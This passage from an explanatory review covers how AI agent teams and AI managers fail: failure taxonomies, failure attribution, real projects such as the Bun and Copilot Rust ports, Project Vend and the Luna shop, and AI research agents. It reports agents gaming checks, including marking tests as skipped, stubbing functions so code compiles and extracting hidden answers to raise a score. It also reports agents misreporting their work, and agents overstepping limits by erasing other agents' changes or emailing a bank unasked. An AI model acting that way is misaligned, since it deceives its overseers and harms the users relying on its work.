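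Pitre and colleagues found that the agents failed to recover from errors in 94.9% of the failed debates, either by not correcting an error or by dropping a correction. This figure isn't very informative, since a debate that contains an error and ends wrongly has nearly always failed to recover. Comparing failed debates with successful ones is more useful. Of 500 debates that reached the right answer, 91% also contained at least one error, and plain reasoning errors were equally common in failed and successful debates. But the agents kept working from a mistaken reading of the question in 60% of the failed debates, compared with 8% of the successful ones.

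Many failures begin in the second round, when the agents first see one another's answers and start to agree. This is one way the errors that Kim and colleagues tried to measure can spread through a team. A group that agrees too early is more likely to ignore a tool's result or a later correction.

### Completed, but not as the user wanted

All of these studies count a run as a failure when its result is wrong, but a run with a correct result can also serve the person who delegated the work badly. For example, an agent might deliver an accurate quarterly report on time but get the March figures by emailing the client's bank without asking. The client would have good reason to be angry, even though the report would pass every test.

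Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, study agentic delegation failures, in which an agent acting for a user departs from the user's expectations of how to carry out the task. They exclude cases where the agent was unable to do the work. Their data are 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026. They identified 23 types of failure, partly by reading posts and partly by having a language model look for types they had missed. A language model then found 6,623 failures in 4,367 of the posts.

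| Group | Share of reported failures | A typical case |
|---|---|---|
| Termination and resources | 29.0% | The agent keeps running after progress has stopped |
| Adherence | 26.8% | The user approves a plan and the agent does something else |
| Misrepresentation | 17.3% | The agent reports updating a file that it never changed |
| Limits of autonomy | 15.7% | An agent that was supposed to advise rewrites the text |
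| Social norms | 6.8% | The agent flatters the user, or gives wrong answers confidently |
| Exposure of information | 2.5% | The agent reveals customers' names and bookings |
| Deceptive optimization | 1.9% | Told to make failing tests pass, the agent marks them to be skipped |

Users can't entirely avoid this risk by writing better requests. A request such as "fix this piece of code" doesn't specify which files the agent may touch, how much it may spend or when it should ask. The agent has to decide these things itself, and the user may not notice an expectation until the agent violates it. An orchestrator that instructs workers has the same difficulty, though most of the Reddit posts concern one person and one agent. Only 0.6% of the failures involved an agent creating helpers it shouldn't have created or giving them too much access.

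The Reddit figures don't measure how often agents fail. People are more likely to post after something strange, expensive or infuriating happens. The communities were mostly about programming, and one devoted to Claude supplied 46% of the posts that reported failures. The language model also missed about a third of the failures in a check against human labels. Mittal and colleagues say they used Reddit to identify the kinds of failure and a survey to estimate how common they are.

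In the survey, 73 experienced users read short scenarios and said whether the same thing had happened to them. The ranking of the 23 types of failure in the survey had almost no correlation with their ranking on Reddit (0.03, where 1 would be a perfect match). For example, 13 of the 16 people asked about excessive flattery and apology had experienced it, but it made up only 1.3% of the failures on Reddit, and none of the 73 users had mentioned it when asked beforehand to recall a failure.

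The survey is limited because only 14 to 17 people rated each type, nearly half the participants were software engineers, and the survey recruited only people who had already delegated work to agents.

Participants expected the most serious types of failure, such as an agent bypassing a security control, to also be the hardest to notice. People can report only the failures they noticed, so the survey probably undercounts these. Experience seems to make people more tolerant. One participant threw away an agent's changes and redid the fix by hand, but rated the failure only slightly serious and was somewhat likely to delegate again. The most common change participants said they would make was to the instructions, at 36%. For false reports, they more often proposed checking the work themselves.

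### Failures of coordination, goals and evaluation

MAST describes failures from the viewpoint of the developer, who wants the system to produce the right result, while *Babysitting AI Agents* describes them from the viewpoint of the person who delegates. Their percentages aren't comparable because they count different things, but both papers' failure types can be sorted by which part of a manager's work went wrong.

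| Part of the manager's work | In MAST | In *Babysitting AI Agents* |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination | Repeating steps, losing history, withholding information, ignoring another agent | Leaving an approved plan, running without progress, creating unnecessary helpers |
| Goal-setting | Departing from the requirements, drifting off the task, not asking for clarification | Widening the task, acting without permission, satisfying a measure but missing its purpose |
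| Evaluation | Missing or wrong checks, stopping too early, not knowing when to stop | Reporting work that never happened, overrating one's own work, stopping too early |

Some failure types fit more than one row. For example, an agent that fails to recognize when to stop may have a poor plan or be unable to detect that it has finished.

In both studies a person supplied the objective, so neither includes a case of an AI system choosing a bad one. The failures in the goal-setting row are failures to understand the objective, stick to it or stay within its limits. Marking tests to be skipped belongs to the metric rung of the ladder, because the agent treats passing the tests as the aim. Researchers separately study goal drift, in which an agent gradually loses sight of its objective over a long job.

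Adherence failures, which include ignored instructions, may have become rarer. They fell from 31.4% to 20.7% of the failures reported on Reddit over the 18 months, while the share for termination and resources rose. Mittal and colleagues suggest that models have become better at following instructions, and that people therefore give them longer jobs with more room for waste. This is plausible, but the adherence share could also have fallen merely because people complained more about other failures.

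Agents clearly still get stuck in endless repetition. Repeating finished steps was the most common type of failure in MAST, and running on without progress was the most common on Reddit. On Reddit, the problem was most common in communities where people run smaller models on their own computers, so it may be less common with the leading models.

Agents also still fail to pass on or act on information. This was the main problem for the 2025 models in *CooperBench*, and in tests by Xiong and colleagues, some 2026 models acting as managers acknowledged a correction and then left it out of the finished document. Poor checking remained common in the debates Pitre and colleagues studied, although the models they used were well behind the best available.

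Nobody seems to have published a MAST-style failure count for teams running on the strongest models of late 2026. In December 2025, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) used the taxonomy again, working with IBM Research to apply it to agents that handle faults in computer systems. They wanted to replace a single success rate with a profile of how each run fails.

### Finding the agent and the step responsible

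Knowing the common types of failure doesn't tell a manager what went wrong in a particular run. Researchers call this problem failure attribution, and Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, were the first to try to automate it. They define the decisive error as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success. More formally, let Z(τ) be 1 if a run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let τ(i, t) be the same run with agent i's action at step t corrected and the later steps adjusted to match. The mistake is decisive if

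Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ(i, t)) = 0

and if several mistakes meet this condition, the one with the smallest t counts.

In a hypothetical quarterly report, a worker reads March's sales as February's at step 4. At step 9, another worker notices that the totals don't match and attributes the difference to refunds. A reviewer approves the report at step 14, and the client finds the mistake at step 20. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that blaming the last visible error confuses detection with cause. In this example, correcting step 4, 9 or 14 could have saved the report.

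Under Zhang and colleagues' rule, the worker at step 4 is at fault. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, instead look for the point at which failure became inevitable. They treat a mistake as recoverable as long as an agent whose job is to catch it has yet to act, so if checking the figures was the reviewer's job, the reviewer at step 14 is at fault. Both answers are reasonable, because retraining the worker would prevent this mistake, while repairing the review might catch others like it. Under the second rule, though, the "correct" attribution depends partly on how the developer divided responsibility, which the trace alone may not show. Some newer work, such as *ASCon* (2026), avoids the choice by allowing several faulty agents and steps in one run.

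People also find it hard to identify which agent and step caused a failure. Three experts spent about 84 hours labeling the 184 failed runs that Zhang and colleagues collected from 127 systems, or nearly half an hour per run, and were unsure of 15 to 30% of their labels. The best automatic methods named the right agent in 53.5% of runs and the right step in 14.2%. Naming the agent is easier because an agent usually acts many times, so a method can pick the wrong step and still name the right agent. *DCFA* (2026) notes that existing methods also get worse as traces get longer.

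Missing information explains part of the poor result. Zhang and colleagues' logs contained what the agents wrote but not what they had been given to read. Chen and colleagues estimate that in at least 21% of those cases, a developer couldn't reliably find the fault from the outputs alone. For instance, if a worker uses February's figures by mistake, a developer can't tell from its output whether it misread the file or received the wrong one.

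They therefore recorded 220 failed runs with the inputs included. The method identified the agent responsible for the failure with 65.9% accuracy and the step with 30.3% accuracy. When they removed the inputs and the description of the system, accuracy fell to about 54% for the agent and 17% for the step. When they let the method rerun parts of the job to test whether a correction would have changed the outcome, accuracy on the step rose to 33.3%.

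These tests used models from 2025 and earlier, so current ones may do better. But the method was given the right answer to the original task, which an AI manager in a real project seldom has. Without that answer, its accuracy at identifying the agent responsible for the failure fell to 59.1%. At that accuracy, a manager that replaced whichever worker it held responsible would replace the wrong one about four times in ten.

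## What happened when AI systems managed real projects and shops?

A company that puts an AI system in charge of real work has to live with the result, whereas researchers can rerun a simulated project. Real projects therefore show which decisions people are willing to hand over. Software companies have gone furthest, and by mid-2026 some of them let agents coordinate rewrites of more than half a million lines of code. AI-run shops deal with customers and employees, who are harder to predict than code, and they have needed much more help from people.

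Most accounts of this work come from companies with an interest in a good result. Cursor sells coding agents, GitHub sells its assistant Copilot, Anthropic owns the software project Bun and sells the model that rewrote it, and the startup Andon Labs gets publicity from its shop. A single success can still show that something is possible, especially when outsiders can download and inspect the program. But these accounts don't show how often such projects succeed, because companies rarely publish the ones they give up on, or which part of the set-up made the difference, because nobody repeated the project with one part changed. A company's admission of failure is usually better evidence than its report of a success, although an amusing failure can also bring good publicity.

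### Cursor's planners and workers

In January 2026, Cursor described experiments in which hundreds of agents worked on one program, some of them for weeks. The first version, described in Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, had no managers. Agents of equal status used a shared file to see what the others were doing, claim a task and record their progress. A lock stopped two agents from claiming the same task, much as in Claude Code's agent teams. But agents held the lock for too long or forgot to release it, and 20 agents did about as much work as two or three. Cursor replaced the lock with a rule that let an agent write to the file unless it had changed since that agent last read it. That worked better, but the agents still avoided hard tasks and made small, safe changes, and none took responsibility for a whole feature.

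Cursor's next version separated planning from execution. Planners read the code, create tasks, and can start more planners for particular areas. Each worker carries out its task without coordinating with the others and adds its changes to the shared program. At the end of each cycle, a judge agent decides whether to continue, and the next cycle starts afresh. Lin reports that this solved most coordination problems. Cursor had also tried an agent that controlled quality and resolved conflicts between workers, but removed it because it delayed the other agents, and the workers could already resolve conflicts themselves.

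In the main test, the agents spent close to a week building a web browser from scratch and wrote over a million lines of code in 1,000 files. People at Cursor chose the project, the roles, the prompts and the model for each role. The agents decided what tasks the project needed, and the judge agent decided whether to continue.

The browser displays web pages with visible faults, which is better evidence that it works than its line count. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Willison, 2026; reposted by Conffab, 2026) reports that the Google homepage looked mostly correct, but its buttons had the wrong styling, a huge plus sign floated near one of them, and a tab had a garbled name. This was still further than Willison had expected anyone to get. Just days earlier, he had predicted that somebody would build a full browser mostly with AI by 2029. He thought existing browser test suites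 would make the job much easier.

Lin reports that hundreds of workers added code to the same copy of the program with few conflicting edits. This is hard to reconcile with Cognition's advice to let only one agent write. A browser may suit parallel writing unusually well, because published web standards already specify much of what each part must do. The conflicting decisions Yan warned about could still have produced a page that is mostly right but has a misplaced plus sign.

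Cursor was more careful with code for its own product. In one project, agents replaced the framework behind its interface, adding 266,000 lines and removing 193,000 over more than three weeks. The new code passed the automated tests, but Lin wrote that it still needed careful review. In another project, an agent made video rendering 25 times as fast, and Cursor had accepted that code by the time Lin's account appeared.

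The system also needed regular restarts because agents drifted from their tasks over long runs. Some agents ran for far too long. Lin says the prompts affected the system's behaviour more than the models or the surrounding software did. The choice of model also mattered. The general-purpose GPT-5.2 planned better than GPT-5.1-Codex, which OpenAI had trained for coding. These are an engineer's impressions from many trials, and no published comparison supports them.

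### The 11-day port of Bun

Bun runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser, and developers download it over 22 million times a month. Jarred Sumner wrote the first version in Zig, a programming language that leaves programmers to release memory after use. Bun's developers kept finding crashes and memory leaks caused by mistakes in releasing memory. Rust, another language, releases memory automatically, and its compiler (the program that turns code into something a computer can run) catches many of these mistakes.

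In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) says he thought porting Bun to Rust by hand would take three engineers about a year, during which they couldn't fix bugs or add features, so he would never have started a manual port. He discloses that Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, that he works there, and that he used a pre-release version of its model Claude Fable 5 for much of the port.

Sumner made two large decisions himself, to port everything at once and to keep the Rust code as close as possible to the Zig code, leaving improvements for later. He then spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate common patterns, and Claude wrote the conclusions into a guide for the other agents. More agents worked out how long each piece of data has to stay in memory. Sumner reviewed the results and tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448.

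One agent translated each file, two others looked for faults, and a fourth applied the corrections. The reviewers saw only the changed code, without the first agent's reasoning, and had instructions to assume the code was wrong. One of them caught code that compiled without errors but would have released the same memory twice. Cognition had also found that its reviewing agent did best when it had no access to the coder's reasoning. Up to 64 agents worked at once, and at peak they wrote about 1,300 lines of code a minute, though none of that code worked yet.

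Sumner had to intervene several times. About two minutes into the full run, agents started using commands that set aside or erase unfinished changes, including those of other agents working in the same folder, so he banned the commands. Giving each agent its own copy of the program would have filled the disk, so he made four copies and put 16 agents on each.

Later, Sumner asked for every part of the program to compile, and Claude got rid of errors by replacing the functions that contained them with empty stand-ins. This met the metric, code that compiled, but not the objective, a program that worked. Agents also wrote long comments to justify workarounds, so Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation. Both habits stopped within hours.

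Sumner responded to each problem by changing the instructions and letting the agents redo the work, which Morris would call working on the loop. For most of the 11 days, he read the agents' output and edited the process that produced it. According to Gergely in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the agents worked through about 16,000 compiler errors between midnight and 11:30 in the morning while Sumner and his team got some sleep.

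The main check was Bun's existing test suite, which is written in TypeScript, a relative of JavaScript, and so could test either version of Bun. On Linux it contains about 60,000 tests, which make almost 1.4 million checks. Two days after the first full run, the number of test files with failures had fallen from 972 to 23. On May 14, once the suite passed on every platform, Sumner confirmed that the tests were really running, tried the program himself, and merged the code. He had also compared much of the code with the original by eye and checked that the reviewing agents were catching discrepancies.

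The work cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, according to Bun. The agents wrote 690 million tokens, or almost 900 for every line in the new program. A typical line takes only about ten, so nearly all of what they wrote was reasoning, review, or code that didn't end up in the program. The overhead was high, but the agents finished in 11 days.

The tests missed some mistakes. Bun's developers know of 19 faults that the port introduced, and they have fixed all of them. In one, an agent had put a temporary value in the code, with a comment saying that a later phase would supply the real one, but none did. As a result, the number of long file names that Bun could store fell from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and some real projects exceeded that limit. The agent had recorded the unfinished task, but only where someone reading that file would find it.

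In another case, a line of code looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. In Zig, it carried out a step and checked the result. In the released Rust version, the compiler removed the check and the step along with it. Developers' test builds kept both, so those builds worked. The new version introduced these 19 faults, but it fixes 128 bugs that users can still reproduce in the old one.

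Sumner reports that Anthropic's Claude Code has run on the new Bun since June 17 and that barely anyone noticed. In July, Willison (2026) found a Bun version number in his copy of Claude Code that was higher than that of any regular release, which supports the first claim. It doesn't show whether users noticed the change, but a company that runs one of its main products on new software has a strong reason to want that software to work.

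Gergely, who writes a newsletter for software engineers, says that repeating this success requires a motivated engineer who knows the code very well, an extremely robust set of tests, and a willingness to spend heavily without knowing how well it will work. Bun had all three. Anthropic owns Bun and sells the tokens, so the port cost it less than the public price. Gergely quotes the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto, who considers the price a bargain but thinks Fable does best on hard, focused tasks with "clear reward functions".

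### GitHub's gradual rebuild

GitHub moved more slowly when it ported the runtime of its assistant Copilot from TypeScript to Rust. The runtime is the harness that manages sessions, tools and calls to the model. GitHub wanted other programs to be able to embed it, which was difficult with the TypeScript version. Stephen Toub, an engineer at GitHub's owner Microsoft, led the port. A rewrite on this scale "wasn't affordable before agents", according to the summary of *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026).

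Sumner had replaced Bun in one step, whereas Toub's team replaced one component at a time. Each replacement was a pull request, a proposed change that other people or programs can check before it is added to the product. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports 128 of them over about 14.5 weeks. GitHub released 135 new versions during the migration, according to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026). The project produced more than 800,000 lines of Rust, most of which agents wrote. Toub said it took about $120,000 in tokens and three weeks of his own time, and estimated that a whole team would once have needed a year or two.

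GitHub's claim that the port was the work of "just one engineer and a team of agents" is true only in a narrow sense, as Jovanović (2026) points out in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*. Toub's colleagues reviewed the work and built the parts that connect the runtime to other programming languages. No one read all 800,000 lines. The team relied on automated tests, human review and the steady series of releases.

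Porting gradually, with frequent releases, partly solves the problem of failure attribution. If something breaks after a release that replaced one component, that component is the first place to look, whereas the fault could be anywhere after a port that replaces everything at once. But people have to keep the old and new parts working together for months, which Sumner wanted to avoid.

In GitHub's own benchmarks, the new runtime is 3 to 6 times as fast as the old one when it runs as a separate program, and 6 to 21 times as fast when it runs inside another program. Users still have to opt in to running it inside another program.

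Both ports suited agents because the existing program already defined what the Rust version had to do. Engineer's Codex argues that this makes a rewrite much easier to check than a new product, where developers often learn by trial and error how an interface should feel or whether a feature should exist. It adds that the old program's hidden behaviour is "exactly what agents miss", and the faults in the Bun port support this.

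People had therefore settled the upper rungs of our goal-setting ladder before the agents began. Sumner and Toub chose the objective, and much of the metric came from existing tests. The agents did a very large share of the coordination and some of the evaluation, but they never had to decide whether the port was worth doing.

### When people can't read everything

Agents can produce code much faster than colleagues can read it. The best evidence on how a company copes comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), in which outside researchers used a mid-sized software company's internal records to follow 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told the developers to use AI to double, within a year, the number of pull requests they completed. In the tenth month, they came close to the target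 or passed it, depending on how one counts.

| Measure | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median size of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Pull requests that AI wrote | Almost none | About 90% |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| Pull requests with an AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

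The company's pull requests tripled while the number of people reviewing them grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many. They mostly coped by approving changes without comment. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while silent approvals roughly doubled.

The share of pull requests that no person reviewed rose from 11% to 32%. The total also tripled, so the number of pull requests without human review rose about ninefold, if the 11% figure is right for early 2025. The chief technology officer's target was based on the number of pull requests, so it reflected the doubling of output but not the change in who checked it.

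Quality didn't visibly suffer. Developers withdrew changes no more often than before and didn't make more fixes afterwards. He and colleagues call these measures coarse. A developer usually withdraws a change only after somebody notices a serious problem, and a subtle mistake may stay hidden for years. Code review also teaches people how the program works, and neither measure would detect a loss of that knowledge.

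AI tools don't explain the whole increase. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of coworkers in the same months, and their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46%. This figure is still uncertain because developers chose when and how much to use AI. The gain was 44% in newer parts of the company's code but only about 12% in older parts, where it was too small to rule out chance. The company didn't limit spending on commercial AI tools, and He and colleagues regard its results as an upper bound on what others might expect.

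These developers mostly worked with one coding assistant each, and large teams of agents would put more pressure on reviewers. Sumner's port added over a million lines in a single pull request. Nobody can review that line by line in a useful amount of time, so he concentrated on the tests and the review process and read only part of the code. This is reasonable when the tests are as thorough as Bun's. The company in He's study had much more varied work, and about one change in three was now merged without a person looking at it.

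### An AI chief executive

A shop manager has no test suite to check decisions against. Anthropic and Andon Labs began Project Vend in 2025 to see whether Claude could run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco lunchroom. The AI shopkeeper, Claudius, lost money, sold tungsten cubes at a substantial loss, and at one point claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), published that December, describes a second phase with newer models and more tools. Claudius could see what it had paid for each item, compare suppliers in a web browser, keep customer records, and collect payment before ordering anything. People still had to approve its purchases.

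Anthropic also gave Claudius a boss, an AI chief executive called Seymour Cash. Cash set targets, such as selling 100 items in a week or making no sales at a loss, and Claudius had to report back. Anthropic hoped that pressure from Cash would end the indiscriminate discounts of the first phase.

One of Cash's messages illustrates how it managed. It set a quarterly revenue target of $15,000, required its own approval for every financial decision, and ruled out any profit margin below 50%. It praised Claudius for reaching 208% of a smaller target, although the shop had earned less than a fifth of the quarterly one. (It also miscalculated the remaining gap by about $64.)

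After Cash arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Some of the generosity moved to more expensive forms, since a 10% discount on a $20 shirt costs the shop $2 and a full refund costs $20. Cash also refused more than a hundred of Claudius's requests for lenient treatment of customers, but it approved about eight times as many, which implies over 800 approvals. The drop in discounts alone would have made Cash look like a stricter manager than it was.

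Cash and Claudius also sometimes chatted all night about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic eventually stopped this with firmer prompts. Anthropic concluded that the shop may have started to make money despite having Cash as its chief executive.

Anthropic gives more of the credit to procedures. In the first phase, Claudius answered requests for new products with low prices and optimistic delivery dates. In the second, its instructions required it to look up both before answering. Prices rose and waits got longer, but the promises became realistic. The lookup rule applied to every request, however persuasive the customer was, while Cash had to decide each case separately. Cash also ran on the same underlying model as Claudius, and Anthropic suspects that both were too eager to please because they were trained to be helpful.

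Separate roles also seem to have helped. A third agent, Clothius, designed and ordered custom goods such as T-shirts and stress balls, many of which made a decent profit. This let Claudius concentrate on food and drinks. Cash, by contrast, mainly made a second judgment on questions Claudius had already considered.

Claudius was meant to propose and Cash to approve, as Fama and Jensen's argument for separating the two roles seems to recommend, but Cash had the same weakness as Claudius. Sharing a model doesn't always make review ineffective, since Claude also reviewed Claude's work in the Bun port and caught real bugs. But those reviewers saw only the code and were told to find fault with it, and the tests could later show who was right. Cash discussed strategy with Claudius at length and had no test for whether a particular customer deserved a refund. These differences may explain why review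 worked better in the Bun port, though nobody has tested them separately.

The ranking of causes in Project Vend is uncertain for the same reason. Anthropic changed the models, tools, prompts and roles while the shop was running, with no clear break between phases. The customers, who were Anthropic employees, had also begun to tire of haggling. The evidence against Cash is stronger than the evidence for procedures, because Cash's approvals and refunds are on record, while the claim that procedures helped rests on Anthropic's judgment.

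People also had to stop deals that both AI managers liked. An engineer proposed a contract to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Cash called the idea brilliant and researched suppliers. Another employee then told the agents that a 1958 American law bans trading in onion futures, and Cash cancelled the plan. When an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius, which had no authority to hire anyone, tried to hire that person as a security officer for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage.

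Claudius also misidentified its boss. During a vote on a name for the chief executive, an employee got Claudius to accept, without evidence, that a whole department had voted the same way. Claudius eventually announced that a staff member called Mihir had been elected the actual chief executive, and the people overseeing the project had to restore Cash. In delegation terms, an outsider briefly changed who the principal was by talking to the delegate.

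Anthropic later let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* try the set-ups from both phases. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), the reporters manipulated the shopkeeper into giving away its entire stock. Most customers don't try to ruin a shop, so this is weak evidence about ordinary trading. It does show that a shop manager that can be manipulated needs limits customers can't override, such as software that refuses any sale below cost.

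### Luna and the late employee

In April 2026, Andon Labs put an AI manager called Luna in charge of Andon Market, a San Francisco shop with human employees. Luna, which runs on Claude models, chose the goods and hired the staff. Unlike the agents in the software projects, it was given decisions about what the business should be.

The shop doesn't seem to be doing well. The SFGate report that Slashdot reposted in September described a shop with no customers and nothing useful to buy, losing money fast. One visit is weak evidence, since it may have fallen at a quiet time. Profit may also be the wrong measure. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the shop except as marketing for Andon Labs. If that is right, the company could count the shop as a success while it loses money, and the losses would be poor evidence of whether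 Luna had served its owner's objective.

In August, news outlets reported that Luna had become the first AI manager to fire a human worker. The employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had written an attendance policy but forgot it until people reminded it. Luna had repeatedly warned the employee, and after the reminder it recommended dismissal. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out, according to *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026).

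The word "fired" therefore overstates Luna's role. Luna wrote the rule and issued the warnings, but a person noticed that the rule now applied, and people made the final decision. This is close to the separation that Fama and Jensen recommend, although a human also had to prompt the proposal.

Luna mostly had trouble following up, which was also a weakness of the strong 2026 models that Xiong and colleagues tested as managers. It could write a sensible policy and apply it when someone raised the matter, but it didn't connect the policy with a growing record of late arrivals. Pandey reports that the experiment highlights agents' difficulty acting without a direct prompt. Ordinary software could easily fix this particular problem by comparing each week's arrival times with the policy and sending Luna the result. As with Claudius, a simple procedure would probably help more than another AI manager.

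Employees and outsiders may care less about how Luna reached its recommendation than about an AI system having a say in who keeps a job. KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* (2026) describes advocates who took the case as a warning about "robo-bosses", and its reporter interviewed the remaining staff about the aftermath. Human review at Andon Labs offers some protection if the reviewers are willing to disagree with Luna.

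This case didn't test their willingness much. Many human managers would also have dismissed someone who was late for three shifts in four after repeated warnings, so agreeing with Luna was easy. A worker who was late half as often and had a sick child at home would have been a harder case for both Luna and the people checking its decision.

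## Can AI systems choose what is worth doing?

Research is a better test of this than the software ports or Luna's shop. A researcher has to choose a question, a measure of progress, an approach and many small steps. In 2026, AI systems made some of these choices under conditions that allow comparison with people.

### Steps and subgoals

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems in mathematics. Most of the results came from one prompt to one agent, according to *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026). OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. A prompt that states a conjecture doesn't list the intermediate results a proof needs, so the model had to find those itself.

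Choosing what is worth doing can take considerable strategic judgment. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) discusses a model's proof that no algorithm can tell, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. According to the paper, the question had stayed open because nobody could define the whole numbers within the fractions using the right kind of formula. The model's proof needs no such definition and relies on two other new results from the same release.

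Agents may choose their steps better when people don't prescribe them. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic) describes research agents that propose ideas, run experiments and build on the results. In preliminary runs, agents did worse when they had to follow a fixed sequence of planning, coding, testing and analysis. They started full experiments too soon, whereas agents without the sequence first ran a small test of an idea's main assumption. Agents without the sequence could also read the records of a failed run, find that a setting had made the training unstable, and try again. A search program that uses only the final score would have dropped the idea.

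### The metric

Wen and colleagues chose both the problem and the metric for their agents. The problem is how to train a strong model when the only teacher is a weaker one, much as people may have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The metric is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (score with correct answers − teacher's score)

Performance gap recovered (PGR) measures how well a student model learns from a weak teacher's answers. A PGR of 0 means the student scores no better than its teacher, and 1 means it scores as well as it would have if it had learned from correct answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

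The agents also raised the score in ways that defeated its purpose. On mathematics questions, they noticed that the most frequent answer was often right, which made the weak teacher unnecessary. On programming questions, they ran the code to see whether it worked. They extracted hidden answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching whether the score rose. The researchers had not predicted these tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found others. Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck in this kind of research is moving from having ideas to designing evaluations. This corresponds to moving up the goal-setting ladder from subgoals to metrics.

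Agents have had few chances to choose their own metrics. Some of the best-documented cases come from AI Village, a public experiment in which the research group AI Digest gives models from several companies a computer each, internet access and a shared chat. In 2025, the agents designed an experiment and recruited 39 people for it, but it had no control condition to compare the results with, according to AI Village's review of the year. In April 2026, the organisers asked the agents to build interactive worlds. Many began competing to have the most pages and hidden "secrets", according to AI Digest's *Build your own interactive world!* (2026). Some worlds claimed more than 100,000 secrets, far more than a visitor could explore. The agents may have chosen counts because they are easy to check, but the counts were a bad measure of whether anyone would enjoy the worlds.

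### Research ideas, before and after testing

A research idea falls somewhere between a subgoal and an objective, because someone else has usually supplied the topic. *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si et al., 2024) reports the first large comparison of ideas from experts and an AI system. More than 100 researchers in natural language processing took part, some writing ideas and others reviewing them without knowing whether a person or the AI had produced them. The system searched published papers, generated 4,000 rough ideas per topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament. Reviewers judged its ideas more novel than the experts' but slightly less feasible.

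In a follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), 43 experts carried out randomly assigned ideas from both sources. Each spent over 100 hours on the work and wrote a four-page paper, which other experts reviewed blind. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) sets out how the scores changed between the proposal and the finished paper:

| Score | Change for AI ideas | Change for human ideas |
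|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

Reading only the proposals, reviewers gave the AI ideas 6.00 for effectiveness and the human experts' ideas 4.83. After the experiments, the scores were 4.13 and 4.78, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The AI ideas therefore did about as well as the human ones, which is a respectable result for a system built in 2024. The reviewers had to guess what the experiments would show, and they were too generous to ideas that sounded new.

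The same difficulty appeared in Wen's work with a 2026 model. When Claude wrote a large pool of specific ideas in advance, the agents did much worse than when they developed ideas as they worked. Many proposals sounded principled but failed, and agents that committed to them wasted time. AI review may not help much with choosing among proposals. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites research in which AI reviewers focused on technical soundness and paid less attention to novelty than experts did.

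### Do agents need a human to point the way?

Wen and colleagues compared nine agents that each started from a different broad direction with nine that chose their own. The directed agents improved faster and finished higher. The others soon converged on a few approaches, such as training a model on its own outputs, a pattern Lattimer and colleagues would call an idea basin.

A later Anthropic study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), found no benefit from human direction. The researchers had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 train smaller models out of ten faults, including deception, flattery and helping with harmful requests. The agents chose the training methods, but people had chosen the faults, the benchmarks for measuring them, and a rule that disqualified any method that damaged a model's general abilities. The overall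 score was a geometric mean, which falls to zero if a method leaves any one benchmark unimproved, so an agent couldn't do well by fixing only the easy faults.

Twenty-eight researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety also contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the faults. They had up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison wasn't fair, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of about 150 scored attempts.

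Chen and colleagues ran a fairer test of whether human direction helps. In 30 runs, the agent started from a human idea, which it had to try faithfully before it could change or abandon it. In another 30, the agent chose its own starting point. The two groups did about equally well. Giving five agents five different human ideas didn't help either.

The two studies may be compatible. Wen's directions were deliberately vague and spread the agents out, which could have helped even if no single direction was especially good. Chen's agents ran on a newer model and began with a shared survey of earlier research, and how widely they explored was unrelated to their scores. In both studies, an agent could test an idea quickly (in about 30 minutes of training in Chen's case), so a poor starting point wasted little time. Human direction might be more valuable where each test takes six months, but neither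 study examined work that slow.

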